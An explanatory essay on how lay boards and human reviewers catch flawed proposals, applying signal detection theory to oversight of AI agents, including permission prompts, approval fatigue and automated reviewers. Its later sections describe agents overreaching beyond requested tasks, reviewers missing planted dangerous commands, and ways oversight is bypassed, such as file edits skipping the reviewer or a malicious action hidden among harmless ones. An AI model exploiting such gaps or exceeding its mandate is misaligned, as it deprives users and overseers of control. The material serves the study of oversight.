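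An AI system may make every request urgent without exaggerating anything. Suppose it can produce a four-hundred-page file in an hour and asks for every answer the same afternoon, whether the subject is a pump or a microbe. A same-day request is then normal for this proposer, so it is no evidence of a flaw, but the ecologist still has only an afternoon to read the file. The board could set its own minimum reading time for each kind of proposal and require a reason for anything shorter. Requests for an exception would then be unusual, and the board could count them.

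## How should weak warning signs and several reviewers be combined?

None of the three cues is strong enough to settle a vote alone, but a proposal can show two or three of them at once. The following frequencies are invented to show the trade-off, and real ones could be quite different:

| Cue | Share of flawed proposals | Share of sound proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 50% | 20% |
| Advisors disagree | 40% | 10% |
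| Unusually urgent | 20% | 5% |

Suppose the cues are also independent, in the same sense as the three advisors. A flawed proposal then shows no cue 24% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8), and a sound one 68% of the time. If the board refuses whenever it sees any cue, it catches 76% of flawed proposals and rejects 32% of sound ones. If it refuses only when it sees at least two, it catches 30% and rejects 3%.

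Out of 1,000 proposals, 20 of them flawed, a rule that vetoes on one cue stops 15 flawed proposals and blocks about 310 sound ones. A rule that requires two cues stops 6 and blocks about 32. The one-cue rule is therefore better only if a flawed proposal does at least 30 times as much harm as a sound one does good.

### Weighing the cues

The best rule takes account of which cues are present and which are missing. Let $c_i$ be what the board observes about cue $i$, present or absent. With independent cues the likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the board should refuse when

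$$\sum_i \log\frac{P(c_i\mid F)}{P(c_i\mid S)} \;>\; \log\frac{(1-p)\,G}{p\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the threshold from signal detection theory, which depends only on the base rate and the stakes. The left-hand side can take eight values, shown here as plain ratios:

| Cues present | Flawed proposals | Sound proposals | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 68.4% | 0.35 |
| Irreversible only | 24% | 17.1% | 1.4 |
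| Urgent only | 6% | 3.6% | 1.7 |
| Disagreement only | 16% | 7.6% | 2.1 |
| Irreversible and urgent | 6% | 0.9% | 6.7 |
| Irreversible and disagreement | 16% | 1.9% | 8.4 |
| Disagreement and urgent | 4% | 0.4% | 10 |
| All three | 4% | 0.1% | 40 |

Irreversibility has a ratio of 2.5 by itself, but only 1.4 when the board also knows that the advisors agree and nobody is in a hurry. If a flawed proposal does 10 times as much harm as a sound one does good, the threshold is 4.9 and the board should refuse when any two cues are present. If it does 25 times as much, the threshold is about 2, so the board should also refuse when the advisors' disagreement is the only cue.

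Every pair of cues in the table has a higher ratio than any single cue, so a board that counted cues would rank proposals almost as well as one that added the logarithms of their ratios. This is common when people combine several weak signs. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared formulas that weight every cue equally with regression, which estimates the best weights from past cases. Equal weights predicted fresh cases better in three of the four studies where he could make that comparison. In one of those three, equal weights correlated 0.48 with professors' later ratings of graduate students, against 0.38 for regression and 0.19 for the admissions committee. Regression predicted better in the fourth study, which had the most data, from 861 psychiatric patients.

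By Dawes's rule of thumb, regression needs 15 to 20 past cases per cue before it does better than equal weights. For three cues that is at most 60 cases, which the board would reach in little more than a year. But by then it would have seen only about one flawed proposal, which is too few to work out how to weight three cues.

Equal weights also beat the average human judge in all five studies that Dawes lists. He thinks people are good at choosing and reading cues but bad at combining them. In a study he cites, doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the doctors' ratings of the separate features did. So the board could have its members record each cue separately and add them up before anyone gives an overall impression of the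 proposal.

The method requires the board to know whether each cue makes a proposal more or less likely to be sound. For urgency it may not know, since a real emergency can make a proposal more likely to be sound. Dawes measured how well formulas rank cases, because most of the choices he had in mind pick the best from a group. A veto is a separate yes or no on each proposal, so the board still has to decide how many cues are enough for a veto, and that depends on the stakes.

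### Asking one question at a time

A board can avoid even counting by using a fast-and-frugal tree, which is a short list of questions asked in a fixed order. For every question except the last, one answer settles the matter and the other leads to the next question. Paramedics use such a tree to sort the injured after a disaster, and their first question is whether the person can walk.

Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, showed that the choice of which answers end the questioning works like the threshold in signal detection theory. If the board asks about irreversibility, then disagreement, then urgency, it can build four trees:

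| Tree | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at the first cue | 76% | 32% |
| Refuse if irreversible; if not, refuse only if the advisors disagree and the matter is urgent | 54% | 20% |
| Approve if reversible; if not, refuse if the advisors disagree or the matter is urgent | 26% | 3% |
| Approve unless all three cues are present | 4% | 0.1% |

Luan and colleagues proved that when two trees ask the same questions in the same order, the first question on which they differ determines which is stricter, whatever comes later.

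The third tree suits a board for which irreversible mistakes cost much more than reversible ones. In the milder of the earlier examples, an irreversible mistake costs €1 million and a reversible one €20,000. Over 1,000 proposals, the tree then has a net benefit of about €4.1 million, compared with about €1.1 million for refusing at the first cue. Refusing at the second cue does almost as well as the tree.

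The order of the questions can matter too. If the second tree started with disagreement rather than irreversibility, it would stop 9 flawed proposals instead of 11, but block 107 sound ones instead of 200. In general, Luan and colleagues recommend starting with the cue that best separates the two groups.

They also compared trees with two other methods on 6,006 combinations of three simulated cues. The average sensitivity ($d'$) was 2.37 for the ideal rule, 1.94 for the trees and 1.92 for a majority vote among the cues. The trees used only 1.75 cues on average. The ideal rule's lead depends on knowing exactly how the cues behave. When the methods had to learn this from past cases, the ideal rule pulled ahead only after about 200 cases, roughly half of which were the kind to be detected, and the board would have to vote for a century to see 100 flawed proposals.

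Trees can also describe what people already do. Luan and colleagues cite Mandeep Dhami's study of 342 bail hearings in two London courts, which found that three questions predicted the decisions better than a formula using 25 cues. In one court, the questions were whether the prosecution had opposed unconditional bail, whether a previous court had imposed conditions or custody, and whether the police had done so. A yes to any of these was enough for restrictions or jail. The study doesn't show whether the judges' decisions were right.

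### When cues overlap

The bail judges relied on other people's opinions, and those people had probably seen one another's decisions. The board's cues may also overlap. For example, a short deadline leaves the advisors less time to settle their differences, so urgent proposals may produce more disagreement whether or not they are flawed.

In an extreme case, an urgent deadline appears only on proposals that the advisors disagree about, and it appears on half of the flawed ones and half of the sound ones. The overall frequencies are the same as before, but once the board knows about the disagreement, it learns nothing more from the deadline. Together, the two cues have a likelihood ratio of 4, where independent cues would have 16. A board that refuses on two cues still catches 30% of flawed proposals, but it now rejects 6% of sound ones instead of 3%, because it counts one warning twice.

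Partial overlap between cues does less damage. In simulations by Luan and colleagues, the trees' average $d'$ fell from 2.17 with independent cues to 1.92 at a cue correlation of 0.3 and 1.76 at 0.6. Before adding a fourth cue, the board should ask whether that cue ever appears without the other three.

### One refusal or a majority?

Several reviewers raise a similar problem. Suppose the board has five members, who judge independently and each refuse 30% of flawed proposals and 5% of sound ones. The result depends on how many refusals it takes to block a proposal:

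| Refusals needed | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 23% |
| Two | 47% | 2.3% |
| Three (a majority) | 16% | 0.1% |

With a majority rule, five reviewers catch fewer flawed proposals than one would, because each reviewer approves most flawed proposals and a majority improves on its members only where they are usually right. Requiring two refusals to block a proposal is the best of the three rules here if a flawed proposal does between about 3 and 28 times as much harm as a sound one does good. Above 28 times, one refusal should be enough to block it.

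Members can also adapt to a majority rule by voting no more readily. Without getting any better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones, they might each reject 61% of flawed proposals and 20% of sound ones. A majority of five would then reject 70% of flawed proposals and about 6% of sound ones. So a majority rule can work well for a lay board, provided that members know to vote no on a fairly weak suspicion.

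Averaging the members' judgments works better still. If each member wrote down how alarming the proposal looked and the board compared the average with a threshold, it could catch 83% of flawed proposals while rejecting only 6% of sound ones. A single veto would catch the same share of flawed proposals but reject about four times as many sound ones. The calculation assumes that members' errors are independent and that their judgments follow the bell curves of signal detection theory.

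*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies the same choice in firms. It compares hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which any one of several units can approve it. With two of the board's reviewers, a hierarchy catches 51% of flawed proposals and rejects about 10% of sound ones, while a polyarchy catches 9% and rejects 0.25%. At the board's base rate of 2% flawed proposals, the hierarchy is better if a flawed proposal does more than about 11 times as much harm as a sound one does good. If 20% of proposals were flawed, the hierarchy would be better once the harm and the good were roughly equal.

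Extra reviewers also take time and money. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weighed these against the gain from checking more thoroughly, and worked out the best size for each kind of organisation and the best level of consensus for a committee.

A town can accidentally create a polyarchy by letting the AI take a refused proposal to another panel. A flawed proposal then fails only if every panel refuses it. If five panels each independently catch 30% of flawed proposals, 99.8% of flawed proposals would get through.

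### Shared briefings and discussion

These figures hold only if the members err independently. But they all read the same covering letter, and if they relied on the same cues in the same way, their five votes would be identical and the voting rule would make no difference. Partial dependence has a smaller effect, as with correlated advisors. If the members gave the same verdict on half of all proposals and judged independently on the rest, the one-refusal rule would catch 57% of flawed proposals instead of 83%, and a majority rule would reject 2.6% of sound ones instead of 0.1%.

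Discussion can spread information that only one member has, as when the fisherman tells the others about the leaking spillway. But if the first speaker is confident and the others defer, the board ends up with one opinion. The board can get some of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgment by having members write down their scores before they talk and again afterward.

### Fear of blame

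Members may also vote no to protect themselves. After more than 140 people died from Posicor, a blood pressure drug, newspapers singled out the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisors who had voted for it. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2014) models how such blame affects a committee.

In their model, every member gains $W$ if the committee approves something good and loses $C$ if it approves something bad. Those who voted for the bad proposal lose a further $K$ in blame. If the committee refuses, everyone gets zero. A yes vote therefore helps a member who favours a proposal only if it decides the outcome, but it exposes the member to blame whenever the committee approves something bad.

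Suppose a proposal has a 2% chance of being bad, $C$ is 20 times $W$, and each of the other members has an 80% chance of voting yes. On a committee of five that decides by majority, one vote is decisive about 15% of the time, and a member does better to vote yes unless $K$ is more than about 4.6 times $W$. On a committee of 25, one vote is decisive less than once in a thousand times, so even a member who wants the proposal to pass does better to vote no once $K$ is just over 2% of $W$.

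Midjord and colleagues proved that if the shared evidence can be wrong, a large enough committee rejects almost everything, however small the blame is. If the members' combined information would always reveal the truth, moderate blame does no harm, because the chance of a collective mistake shrinks as fast as the chance of casting the deciding vote as the committee grows. The reservoir board is in the first situation, since no number of lay members can correct a mistake in the file they all rely on.

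The proof allows each member's share of the blame to shrink as the committee grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the committee's size. If members split the blame equally, each share shrinks faster than that, so whether the proof applies depends largely on whether the public blames individuals or the board.

Requiring unanimous approval, which lets any one member veto, can solve the problem if the members have shared what they know. Nobody can vote no and hope that the others will pass the proposal anyway, so each member faces the same choice as a person deciding alone. Without discussion, this rule leads to many false rejections, but members who have pooled their information will mostly agree. The board might also reduce the pressure by publishing its decision without the individual votes, though this would make it harder for the public to hold members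 to account.

The evidence from real committees is weak. Midjord and colleagues collected data on 174 FDA advisory meetings, with between 3 and 26 voting members. Each additional member was associated with a drop of 1.3 percentage points in the share of yes votes (p = 0.08), which chance could fairly easily explain. After they adjusted for differences between the FDA's committees, the drop was 0.9 points (p = 0.29). The data also don't show whether the larger committees were voting against bad drugs or good ones.

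The EDPS described a fear of wrongly overriding a system, so blame may have the opposite effect when the proposer is an AI system with a good reputation. Either way, blame changes the members' threshold, not their sensitivity.

### What a lay crowd knows

The best-known evidence in favour of lay groups comes from fact-checking news. In a 2021 paper, Jennifer Allen and colleagues took 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking and asked about 1,100 Americans to rate them after seeing only the headline and opening sentence. Three professional fact-checkers researched the full articles. The average rating of a politically balanced group of roughly a dozen to twenty people agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

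The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.6, so the crowd was matching specialists who often disagreed. That is still impressive for people who had read two sentences. Averaging helped because each person rated the articles alone and the group's political balance let some biases cancel out.

But the crowd also knew a good deal about the subject, even if each reader knew only a little. The headlines were in ordinary language and mostly concerned politics, health and public figures, so readers could judge the content by asking whether a claim fitted with everything else they had heard. By the earlier test, the ratings would have been nearly worthless if the headlines had been in a language nobody in the crowd could read.

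The reservoir board has no such background in gene transfer, and adding more members who lack it won't help. If each member refuses 20% of both flawed and sound proposals, a board of five on which anyone can veto will refuse 67% of both, and a larger board will refuse more. Averaging the members' judgments removes the mistakes they make separately, but it can't give them knowledge that none of them has.

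Some claims in the AI's file may be more like headlines. For example, the AI may assume that people no longer swim below the dam, or that farmers downstream could manage for a month without river water. Twenty residents who rated these claims separately might well do better than an engineer from another city. Someone, preferably not the AI, would first have to find the claims in the four hundred pages and put them into plain language.

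## How many harmful AI actions do people stop when asked to approve them?

The reservoir board's 60% catch rate is invented, but researchers have begun to measure real ones. Most of the evidence comes from AI agents that write software or run errands and ask the user's permission before some actions. In three experiments from the second half of 2026, people overseeing such agents stopped 14%, 39% and 60% of the harmful or faulty work they were shown.

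### What the three experiments found

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest such test. Claude Code is the company's programming agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

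Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

People did much better in an experiment with an everyday assistant. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated AI assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

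Refusal rates for individual actions varied widely around the average. Of these 34 people, 79% refused to let the assistant announce their trip publicly, and 68% refused a $25 airport lounge pass. About 65% refused each of four other actions: buying $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading recent bank transactions and reading private messages. Only 12% refused a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight.

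The people who didn't stop the phone call may have been glad of it. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, but a proposal is flawed only if accepting it turns out worse than refusing it. Some unrequested actions are welcome, so some of the apparent missed errors may be actions people were happy to accept. Excluding the phone call, the group's catch rate would be 68%.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, the harm was a mistake in the agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and in two it failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem.

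Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They noticed about 45%, which is the more relevant rate for a veto because a veto holder doesn't have to repair the defect. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects they met and advanced programmers 57%. Only one participant in twelve noticed that the agent's code merged classes that were merely back to back, while nine in twelve noticed that it ignored refunds when adding up a bill.

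The researchers don't report what share of the visible defects participants caught, or how often participants wrongly suspected correct code. The share of visible defects caught would mean little, because participants were supposed to move on only once the checks passed.

Participants who missed a defect had usually tried to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the compulsory checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look again. But they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases, and they misread it in five of those. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

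### Putting the results on one chart

These results ought to fit on the chart of catch rate against false rejection rate, but only Yan's experiment supplies both coordinates:

| Reviewers | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's 34 participants | 60% | 6% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's 1,053 testers | 14% | Not measured (3% if borrowed from ordinary users) | 0.8 with the borrowed figure |
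| 36 programmers with silent defects | 39% | Not measured | Unknown |

Yan's participants land almost exactly on the reservoir board's invented rates, which is a coincidence.

The borrowed 3% is the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. It comes from people other than the testers, working on their own projects, and it covers all prompts, including any dangerous ones. Users also refuse harmless commands for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a change of mind. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, says that users accept 93% of prompts rather than 97%. With a false rejection rate of 7%, the testers' $d'$ would be about 0.4. If the testers had refused 14% of harmless prompts, as they did harmful ones, $d'$ would be zero, and the published results don't rule that out.

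Even a complete chart would compare different abilities. Anthropic calls its planted commands clearly dangerous, so a tester who read the prompt could presumably have seen the problem, and the 14% mostly measures whether people were reading. Finding a silent defect took programming skill as well as attention. Yan described every action in plain words, such as "Read your private messages", so participants only had to compare the description with what they had asked the assistant to do, which is closer to judging a proposal's content than to reading outward signs.

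The share of bad actions also differed greatly, from seven in 18 for Yan's participants to perhaps one in dozens for Anthropic's testers. At a realistic base rate, such as one dangerous command in 1,000, reviewers with a catch rate of 14% and the borrowed false rejection rate of 3% would refuse about 220 harmless commands for each dangerous one they stopped. That may still be worthwhile for a programmer, who loses a few seconds when an agent has to try something else.

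Yan's paper is a single-author preprint, and its participants spent pretend money on a pretend trip. They took about eight seconds over each decision. Anthropic's study has a larger sample, but the company had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated reviewer. The announcement doesn't include any of the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

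### Why do people stop looking?

Anthropic does not explain the testers' decline, though it suggests that users' review of prompts can become habitual. Psychologists call it habituation when people respond less and less to something they meet repeatedly. Permission prompts look much the same each time, and the user has probably approved many without visible harm, so clicking "approve" becomes automatic. People who work with agents often call this approval fatigue.

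In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about approval prompts. Of the 107 who answered this part, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they probably review less carefully than they report. One interviewee said that reviewing defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

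Many users turn off some or all approval prompts, and they can't veto actions they are never asked about. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

The rarity of harmful actions may matter as much as repetition. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments suggested that rarity mainly makes people more ready to answer "nothing there" and quicker to stop searching, rather than less able to tell a tool from other objects.

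Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans and colleagues added mammograms with known results to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those mammograms, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer.

Some of these misses are slips. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people rarely missed rare targets if they could go back and correct their last answer, which suggests that they had answered before they finished looking. Other researchers found that the misses persisted in harder searches even when people could correct them. Disabling the approve button for a few seconds might therefore catch some errors, though nobody in these studies was judging commands, and a long command takes more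 thought than a picture.

Anthropic's experiment can't separate the two effects, because a tester who saw the dangerous command after 50 harmless ones had both answered more prompts and gone longer without seeing a dangerous one. The two effects also may not explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%. Testers who approve everything quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command.

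If people miss harmful actions because they are asked for approval too often, an agent should ask less often. If they miss them because such actions are rare, reviewers need to see more of them, and planted ones would be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions had performed. They may have just got used to the tasks, but several said that learning of a failure made them check harder.

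Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how a reviewer could stop more dangerous actions by being asked to approve fewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 prompts, after which each further prompt cuts reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A screening program scores 125 possible actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to the reviewer. When the reviewer sees all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions get through. When the reviewer sees only the riskiest 64%, 42% get through, even though the program now lets some dangerous actions through without review.

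Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The curve also overstates how well a reviewer does at the start, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh. In the simulation, an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by burying one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. This worked 40% of the time when the program sent nearly every action to the reviewer, and never when it sent only a quarter of them.

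### Why do people reject plans but not actions?

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and describes something the user cares about, while a permission request may be a line of code and the fortieth request that day.

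But the gap doesn't require any difference in attention. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each step of a 16-step plan, and the objections are independent, the user will object to at least one step in 39% of plans.

Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command, which interrupts work already under way. A user who rejects a plan can tell the agent what to change and get a new one, so rejecting a plan is often a way of revising it, and many of the rejected plans were probably harmless but not what the user wanted. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, because a plain "no" leaves that unclear. Neither percentage shows what share of flawed proposals users caught, because nobody knows how many of the plans or commands were flawed.

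Timing may have its own effect on what people approve. A second group in Yan's experiment, of 35 people, set standing rules before the day began for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to allow or deny every action.

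Before the day began, these participants had also said how the assistant should behave in eight similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" for an action was later asked to approve it, and in 24 of those cases they did. So some people approve an action in the middle of a task after rejecting it in advance. The comparison is exploratory, and people who choose "ask" may differ from those who choose "never", but it supports asking people before the work starts.

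Asking people early doesn't ensure that they see what is wrong with the answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers then built a new display around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. It helped them find errors faster, but it didn't make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate, and it left them more confident when they were wrong.

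### Letting another AI answer the prompt

In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative to the human reviewer, Claude Code sends the proposed action to a second AI model instead of asking the user. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first blocked. If the second pass also blocks the action, the agent must try another approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions on every subscription plan now start in auto mode.

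The automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so human and automated review together would have stopped 943. The testers were less likely to refuse the commands that the automated reviewer missed (5%) than those it blocked (15%).

Other tests of the automated reviewer give very different results:

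| Test | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: commands shown to the testers | 89% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent overreaching | 83% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous tasks, all actions | 19% | Not comparable |
| Ji and colleagues: only the actions the reviewer saw | 30% | 32% |

The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 128 requests for work on servers and software. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open exactly what the agent was allowed to touch or how much risk it could take. The agent then made 253 changes, and the researchers judged each one.

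One reason for the low catch rate is that many of the changes never went to the reviewer. As BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* explains, 93 of the 253 were file edits, which Claude Code allows without review. Anthropic lets agents edit files inside the user's project because the user can inspect the edits later through version control, which keeps a history of the files. But an agent that can't delete something by command can sometimes get the same effect by editing a file. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October paper that tested the system again, file operations that Claude Code allows inside the working folder still skip the reviewer.

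The last row is more worrying, because the reviewer blocked harmful actions slightly less often than harmless ones, so its refusals on these tasks didn't help identify which actions were harmful. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, since ambiguous requests are a different kind of work. Anthropic's account of the 52 real cases also suggests that ambiguous requests are hard to judge. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

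Automated reviewers are well suited to catching danger that is visible in the command itself, because they read every command and don't tire. Consent depends on what the user meant, which the user knows better than any model. Some of the ambiguous cases would therefore be easy for a person who read an approval prompt that clearly showed what the agent was about to affect.

Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do riskier work. The comparison would also be misleading if the systems flagged sessions in one mode more readily than in the other. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.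 Its earlier post called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, but the testers suggest that such people are uncommon.

In a test with 44 participants, Yan had an AI model decide in advance which of the 18 actions to allow and which to refer to the user. It referred ten, including all seven unrequested ones. Blocking all ten would have stopped every unrequested action and three of the 11 necessary ones. The participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions and 3% of the necessary ones. Seven of the ten prompts were for unrequested actions, so the rarity of such prompts can't explain why participants approved so many.

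Per person, asking the user rescued about 2.7 necessary actions and let through about 3.2 unrequested ones. The user's decisions therefore helped only if an unrequested action did, on average, less than about four-fifths as much harm as a necessary one did good. An unneeded lounge pass might meet that condition, but giving a stranger access to somebody's bank records probably wouldn't.

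## How often do non-experts spot flaws in expert work?

A tester who approves a dangerous command could usually have seen the danger by reading it, but the members of the reservoir board could read all four hundred pages and still not see what was wrong. Researchers have tested people in the board's position by showing them expert work whose quality was already known, either because the researchers had planted the flaws or because later evidence had shown whether the work held up.

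### Judges and lawyers

Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, asked judges whether they would let a psychologist testify in a sexual harassment case. Her evidence was her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour toward women at work. Some judges read about a sound version of the study, and others read about one of three flawed versions:

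- No control group: the study had no comparison group of men who had not seen the material.
- A confound: the groups also differed in some other way, so nobody could tell which difference had produced the result.
- Possible experimenter bias: the people collecting the data knew what the study was supposed to find and could have nudged it that way.

In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010), 17% of judges would have admitted the sound study, 11% the one without a control group, 17% the one with the confound and 24% the one open to bias. If we count exclusion as a veto, 89%, 83% and 76% of judges would have vetoed the three flawed studies. But 83% would also have vetoed the sound study, so the judges did no better than chance at telling flawed studies from sound ones.

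Some judges may have excluded the testimony for legal reasons unrelated to the science. That would explain a high rate of exclusion, but not why the flaws didn't affect the rate. Judges with scientific training rated the confounded study lower than untrained judges did, but the two groups gave similar ratings to the versions with the other two flaws.

Kovera reviews later work of this kind in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Given the same materials, 95% of attorneys said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, whatever the quality of the study. Attorneys are supposed to object to the other side's expert, so this result reflects their job more than their scientific judgment. In another experiment, the judges were likely to admit testimony about a student's intelligence whether or not the test behind it was reliable. The judges' threshold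 for admitting testimony differed greatly between the two experiments, but they did not distinguish good evidence from bad in either one.

Judges seem to overestimate how well they understand expert testimony. McAuliff and Duckworth cite a national survey in which only 5% of state judges clearly understood falsifiability (whether evidence could prove a theory wrong) and 4% sufficiently understood error rates. In a different survey, nearly 80% of judges said expert testimony was rarely too technical for them. A reviewer who wrongly believes they understand a proposal has little reason to look for outward signs of flaws.

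### Jurors

Jurors did a little better. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008) gave 248 jury-eligible people a similar harassment case with the same four versions of the expert's study (*Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*). They rated the evidence lower than in the sound version only when the control group was missing, and their verdicts did not differ across the versions.

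McAuliff and Duckworth repeated the test with 223 people in southern California and a case about child abuse. An expert for the defence described an experiment on how easily questioning can distort children's memories. An assistant had questioned ten-year-olds about a medical check-up, asking half neutral questions and the other half misleading ones. In one flawed version, every child was asked misleading questions. In the second, the neutral questions covered the main events and the misleading ones covered minor details. In the third, the assistant knew what the researchers expected to find.

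Participants rated the evidence on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the sound study 4.85 on average, the one with no control group 3.77, the confounded one 4.28 and the one open to bias 4.32. Only the gap between the sound study and the one with no control group was statistically significant. Dividing the gaps by the spread of the ratings gives a rough $d'$ of 0.9 for the missing control group and 0.5 for each of the other flaws. If jurors had set a threshold that excluded 6% of sound studies, they would have excluded about 25% of studies without a control group and 14% of studies with either of the other flaws. The 14% may be too high, since the two smaller gaps could be due to chance.

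Most participants had noticed the facts that made the studies flawed. In a quiz afterwards, 93% of those who read the version without a control group knew that the children had heard only misleading questions, and 90% of those who read the third version knew that the assistant had been aware of the predicted result. But most apparently didn't see why the assistant's knowledge mattered. Closer attention would not have helped them, though it would have helped many of the people who approved dangerous commands.

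A missing control group may be easier for non-experts to spot because many people have heard of control groups. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, cites a survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. But in an earlier experiment that McAuliff and Duckworth describe, only jurors who enjoy hard thinking rated a study with a control group higher than one without.

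Jurors also do better when somebody shows them the flaw. In studies covered by Kovera's review for the Association for Psychological Science, a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise a missing control group but not an unreliable psychological test. An opposing expert usually just made them more sceptical, as in Levett and Kovera's experiment, but did help when using a visual demonstration to show them the flaws and explain why they undermined the conclusions. So a lay reviewer can sometimes evaluate a flaw that someone else has found. The reservoir board would need an ecologist who had found the missing bacterium and could explain the problem with a good diagram.

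### What did the judges and jurors rely on instead?

Kovera and McAuliff told some judges that a peer-reviewed journal had published the research, a credential that people who can't judge a study might rely on, but this made no difference to their decisions. In McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment, publication did not improve jurors' ratings of the evidence either. Its only effect was that, when the study had no control group, jurors thought the defendant more likely to be guilty if his expert had published it. This is odd, since the expert was testifying for him, and it may be a fluke.

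The researchers assigned publication at random, so sound and flawed studies were equally likely to be published. Publication therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 in these experiments, and people who ignored it lost no accuracy. Outside the experiments, published research may well be sounder on average.

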